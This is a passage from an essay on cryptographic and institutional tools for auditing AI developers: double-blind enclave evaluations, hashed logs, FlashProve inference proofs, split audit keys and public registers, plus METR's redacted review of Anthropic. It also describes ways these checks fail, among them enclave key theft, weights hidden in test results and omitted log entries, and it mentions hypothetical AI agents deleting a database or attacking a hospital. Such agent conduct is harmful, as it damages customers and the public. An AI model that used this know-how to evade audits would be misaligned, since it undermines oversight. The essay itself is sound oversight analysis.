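This took 28 minutes with everyone on one call. Moving the files, running the test and returning the results took 71 seconds, and people spent most of the remaining time agreeing on what to run. The pilot protected no real secrets, though. It used GPT-2, a small model OpenAI published in 2019, in place of Anthropic's model, and the institute's test was five rows from a public biology dataset.

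Google DeepMind went further in August 2026 with a double-blind evaluation, described in Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026), *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* reports that the auditing organisation AVERI, and then Singapore's AI Safety Institute, put unpublished questions to Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. The evaluators could not see the model's weights, and Google could not see the questions or the answers.

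That is good evidence that the method works for one small commercial model, which was already more than a year old. It is weaker evidence that the method would work for a model spread over hundreds of chips. Trask and colleagues warned that the timing of messages between chips could leak secrets at that scale.

An enclave could remove much of the reason for the European Commission's disabled-logging clause, since the Commission could hide its questions while the developer's security logs kept running. But like chip attestation, it replaces trust in an escrow agent with trust in the hardware, and above all in the manufacturer's signing keys. In October 2025 academic researchers demonstrated TEE.fail, an attack that extracts secret keys from enclaves on Intel and AMD processors. It requires physical access to the server and equipment costing less than $1,000. The Gemini test ran on Google's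 own cloud, so the company under test also controlled physical access to the servers. For a hostile inspection, a data centre that both sides guard would be safer.

The results can leak secrets too, because someone could write a test that hides pieces of the model's weights among its scores. Limiting the results to one megabyte would cap the leak at a millionth of a one-terabyte model.

### Fingerprints that fix a log's contents

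An enclave protects a test, but an auditor may also need to know that nobody has edited last month's log. A hash function can help by turning a file of any length into a short fingerprint, typically 256 bits. With a sound hash function, nobody knows a practical way to change the file without changing the fingerprint.

If a developer publishes the fingerprint of each day's log at midnight, an auditor who opens the log a year later can recompute the fingerprint and check whether the two match. The developer should first mix a secret random number into each record, as Lotus did with its 24-bit field, so that an outsider can't identify a record by guessing.

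The developer can also build the fingerprint in layers, so that an auditor can check one record without seeing the others. With four records, the developer hashes each one with its random number, hashes the results in pairs, and then hashes the two resulting values into a single published value. To check the second record, an auditor needs only that record, its random number, the hash of the first record and the combined hash of the third and fourth. To check one record in a log of a billion, the developer would supply 30 hashes, totaling less than a kilobyte.

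Published fingerprints might have shortened the argument over whether OpenAI had kept its chats, because a missing or altered chat would have left a fingerprint with no matching chat. If a user deletes a chat, the developer can still erase the text and its random number, and the remaining fingerprint reveals nothing useful.

However, a hash can't show that a record was true when the developer wrote it. A developer that leaves an agent's action out of the log can still publish a valid hash of the incomplete log. Clipper's checksum had the same weakness. The hash still makes cheating harder, because the developer has to omit the action at the time, before it knows which actions anyone will ask about.

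### Proofs about a secret model

Developers can fingerprint weights as well as logs, but an outsider with only the fingerprint can't tell whether a particular answer came from those weights. A developer can use a zero-knowledge proof to show that it did without revealing the weights.

Such a proof is useful only if checking it takes much less work than running the model. Most of the work in running a model is multiplying large tables of numbers, and an old shortcut can check the result of a multiplication without repeating it. Suppose a developer says that multiplying two tables, each 10,000 numbers by 10,000, gives a certain third table. Repeating the multiplication by the ordinary method takes a trillion steps. A checker can instead choose 10,000 random numbers, multiply them through the first two tables in turn, and compare the result with what the third table gives. This takes about 300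 million steps, and if even one entry is wrong, the results will almost certainly differ. Zero-knowledge systems combine similar checks with encryption-like methods that hide the tables from the checker.

Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) presents FlashProve, a prototype that lets a developer commit to a model and then prove that each response came from it. Razzaq's *Anthropic Releases FlashProve* (2026) reports a speed of 110 tokens (words or parts of words) a second on a single H100, a data-centre chip. The model was Llama 4 Maverick, which has 400 billion learned numbers. In 2024, a system called zkLLM needed up to 15 minutes for one pass through a model one-thirtieth that size.

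Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* that proving inference still has an overhead of 70 to 95 times. That is practical for an inspection. A test of 10,000 questions, with each question and answer totaling 10,000 characters, comes to roughly 25 million tokens, which one chip could prove in under three days. But a service handling ten billion tokens a day would need more than a thousand chips just for the proofs.

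An auditor could ask for proofs of a random sample instead. If a developer secretly used a cheaper model for 1 percent of its answers, a sample of 500 would have a 99.3 percent chance of including at least one of them. The developer must not know in advance which answers the auditor will choose. Proving one answer in a thousand at 95 times the normal cost would add less than 10 percent to the computing bill.

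FlashProve therefore works well against model swapping, and nobody has to hand over the weights. It does not show that the model is safe, because a valid proof can accompany instructions for making a weapon.

### A public register of each use

The 1997 report objected most strongly to secret access, because the people with the best reason to notice misuse would never know about the access. A public register can restore some public scrutiny. Each time an official uses an access power, the register would record the date, the institution, the legal basis and roughly what the official opened, but not the name of anyone under investigation.

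Secret investigations need a delay before details become public. Frankle, Park and colleagues proposed a way to provide this for American surveillance orders in *Practical Accountability of Secret Processes* (2018). A judge would immediately publish something like a fingerprint of each order and reveal suitable details later. The public would know that the order existed, and the judge could not quietly change or withdraw it before then. Web browsers already rely on public logs of website certificates to help catch false ones, so the basic technique works at very large scale.

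A public register would have helped in Athens only if every tap had passed through it. The intruders kept their taps off the official list and would have kept them off a public one too. A register is much more useful against an official who abuses a legitimate system than against a hacker who avoids it.

### An audit key worked through

These methods can be combined to protect stored logs. Suppose a developer keeps readable working logs for 30 days and an encrypted archive for 180. Each night, the system would do the following:

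1. It creates a new key, encrypts the day's log and publishes the log's fingerprint.
2. It splits the key into three shares. One goes to the developer, one to the regulator and one to a holder whom a court has appointed. It then erases the whole key.
3. Any two holders can combine their shares to open that day's log, and they must record the opening in a public register.
4. After 180 days, all three holders destroy their shares for that day.

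A straight line shows how any two shares can be enough. Let Ana's old key, 7391, be the height at which the line starts, and let it rise by a secret random amount, say 1250, at each step. The developer gets the height after one step, 8641. The regulator gets the height after two steps, 9891, and the court's holder gets the height after three, 11,141. To recover the key, the developer and the regulator double 8641 and subtract 9891, which gives 7391. A single height could belong to a line from any starting point. (Real systems make the numbers wrap around, as Ana's cipher did, so that a share's size gives no hint.)

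Suppose an AI agent deletes a customer's database on March 3, and the regulator asks about it in May, after the working log has been deleted. The regulator specifies the day, the customer and the legal authority for its request. If the developer agrees, it contributes its share of the key. If it refuses, the court's holder can hear both sides and decide whether to contribute the court's share instead. Once two holders agree, they rebuild the key on an offline computer in the developer's building and check the log against its fingerprint. They then copy out the agent's actions and erase the key, leaving the logs for the other 179 days encrypted.

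One day's log may still contain billions of messages. The developer could reduce the exposure by sorting customers into a thousand groups and giving each group a separate key every day. Over the life of the archive, that makes 180,000 keys and 540,000 shares, which would take up about 17 megabytes at 32 bytes per share. The cryptographers of 1997 worried about the expense of managing many separate keys. Storage is no longer much of an obstacle, but three institutions would still have to pay people to guard the shares.

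If a hacker copies the regulator's shares, he can't open anything without a second set and the encrypted logs. The holders can also make the stolen shares useless without changing the keys. They add a second line that starts at zero and rises by, say, 400 at each step, which makes the new shares 9041, 10,691 and 12,341. The developer's and regulator's new shares still combine to give 7391. But the stolen 9891, combined with the developer's new 9041, gives 8191, which is the wrong key. The holders should do this every month, since a holder may not notice a theft, and they must erase the old shares each time.

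An intruder in the developer's live systems doesn't need any shares, because he can read messages as they arrive and take the last 30 days of working logs. He might also change the logging software to send him shares, much as Juniper's intruders changed a constant in its software. Regularly practising the opening of a day of invented records would reveal shares that don't work, but might miss extra copies of shares.

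A dishonest official who wants to read a former spouse's chats has to deceive or recruit someone at a second institution. Deception is probably easier, particularly if the court's holder approves dozens of requests a week. The register may help the developer notice access it did not expect. The register would not help if the regulator and the court's holder combined their shares privately, so tamper-resistant devices should hold the shares and release them only after a register entry.

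The two would also need the encrypted archive, which the developer keeps. That is a useful obstacle, but it also lets the developer destroy an embarrassing log. The published fingerprint would show that something was missing but could not restore it. Giving the court's holder a copy of the encrypted archive would preserve the log, but would also create another place to steal it from.

The archive hardly matters in an urgent incident, because the developer can read the working logs at once if, for example, an agent is attacking a hospital's computers. Clipper's planners, by contrast, wanted keys within two hours because the telephone company could not decrypt the call. A regulator needs its own fast access to the logs only when a developer is unreachable or won't cooperate.

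In an emergency, the regulator and the court's holder could each keep an officer on call who may open one customer group's log for one day. A judge would review the decision afterwards. False requests are most likely to succeed when approvals are hurried, so the register should count emergency openings separately. A rise from two a year to two hundred would be a warning that officials were using the exception as their normal procedure.

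Destroying the shares restores much of the protection that forward secrecy provides, even if a thief has already copied the encrypted archive. One holder who secretly keeps a share can't defeat that protection alone. A court could remove it by ordering all three holders to stop destroying shares, much as Judge Wang ordered OpenAI to stop deleting chats.

### How long the encryption has to last

Destroying keys protects a stolen archive only while the encryption remains unbroken. On December 5, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics underlying some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies did not name the affected methods. They said the findings posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect NIST's post-quantum standards, which are newer methods designed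 to withstand quantum computers.

Both companies had planned to move their systems to the new standards several years from now, but will now do so by the first half of 2027. Thieves can keep recording vulnerable traffic until then. Three days earlier, the NSA had warned that adversaries were already collecting encrypted data to read later (Faisal, 2026, *NSA Urges Immediate Move to Post-Quantum Encryption After AI Cryptography Warnings*).

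The audit-key design encrypts the archive with one cipher and usually protects the key shares with another method on their way to the holders. If the second method fails, someone who recorded the delivery of two shares could rebuild the key years after the holders had destroyed theirs. Carrying the shares by hand, as Clipper's agents carried floppy disks, avoids this risk.

Splitting the key is more secure than the cipher, because a single share is consistent with every possible key and no advance in mathematics can extract the key from it. For a small, very sensitive file, the holders could split the file itself instead of encrypting it. Each share would be as large as the file, which is fine for a ten-megabyte incident report but burdensome for a year of conversations.

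Michele Mosca, a mathematician who works on quantum computing, suggested adding the years the data must stay secret to the years needed to change the encryption. If the total is longer than the time until someone can break the old method, the change will come too late. For example, if the change takes one year and the break comes in ten, a test report that must stay secret for two years is safe, but a conversation about a diagnosis that must stay secret for 50 years is not. Nobody knows when a break will come, and AI has made it harder to predict.

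A developer can add a second layer of newer encryption to an old archive without opening it, but can't do so for a copy that a thief already has. The newer encryption may also fail. In July 2026, CyberScoop reported that Anthropic's researchers had used Claude Mythos Preview to find weaknesses in a cryptographic scheme proposed for post-quantum use and in a simplified version of AES, the standard cipher for stored data. Neither weakness affected software in use.

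Being able to change methods therefore matters more than trusting any one of them. In *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, Otto (2026) draws this lesson from the NSA's warning. DiMolfetta (2026), in *NSA urges faster shift to quantum-resistant encryption*, adds that some equipment bought now may be impossible to secure later. A regulator that buys sealed devices to guard its shares could repeat Clipper's mistake of fixing a secret for the life of a chip.

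### What METR saw and what it could publish

METR spent eleven weeks at Anthropic studying how much AI was speeding up the company's own research, which no hash or proof could have shown. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

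For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and METR could disclose any redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted material. METR wrote that Anthropic had redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic said it did this because the information could speed up other developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions and a table describing the important evidence that it could and could not discuss.

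Access to the evidence made a difference even though the public could not see most of it. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares two versions of a risk report that Anthropic wrote in August. In the public version, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, it put its central estimate just under two and said it was plausible that the true figure was higher. METR, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models of July 15 was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

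Readers can see METR's judgement but can't repeat its analysis. Anthropic's reason for secrecy is plausible, since rivals would study the details, but the company also had an interest in how its progress looked. One remedy is to show the full report to a second reviewer under the same confidentiality terms, which would reveal the secrets to a few more people without publishing them.

Secrecy on this scale is avoidable. The reviewers of an earlier Anthropic report judged its redactions justified on balance (METR, 2025). METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, under terms that included access to their models' raw reasoning. Apart from exceptions noted in the report, no redactions mattered to its conclusions.

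METR worked at Anthropic's invitation, but it would be unfair to treat it as captive for that reason. It accepted free use of Anthropic's models but no payment. In May 2026, it publicly concluded that another of Anthropic's risk reports did not adequately support its own conclusion (METR, 2026), and Anthropic still let the evaluators in that August.

But the developer decides whether to invite evaluators back. According to *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026), Anthropic declined to let the UK's AI Security Institute test Claude Mythos 5.1 before release, although it had worked with the institute before. METR acknowledged in 2025 that its methods would not withstand a developer trying to game the review. Voluntary access works best with developers that have little to hide, so a regulator needs the legal power to require access from the others, even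 if it rarely uses that power.

### Where outsiders need to go deeper

Casper, Ezell and colleagues argued in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) that auditors who can only query a model will miss faults they could find by examining its internal activity or retraining a copy. An enclave can run such experiments, but exploratory work changes direction constantly. If every new script needed a 28-minute meeting, a hundred scripts would take about 47 hours in meetings. Supervised researchers in the developer's building could do the same work much faster.

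Investigators also need more than hashes and proofs after a break-in. If an intruder may have altered the logging software, investigators have to examine the machines it ran on, including parts that nobody thought to record beforehand. Cryptography also can't help with questions about people, such as who saw a warning and decided to continue, though METR's interviews could.

A developer could also publish correct fingerprints for every model it declares and still keep a powerful one secret. To find it, inspectors would have to compare the declared work with the developer's chips, electricity use and computing bills, and visit the data centre if the figures did not match. They could do this without copying the weights, but they would need a right to enter places the developer had not chosen to show them.
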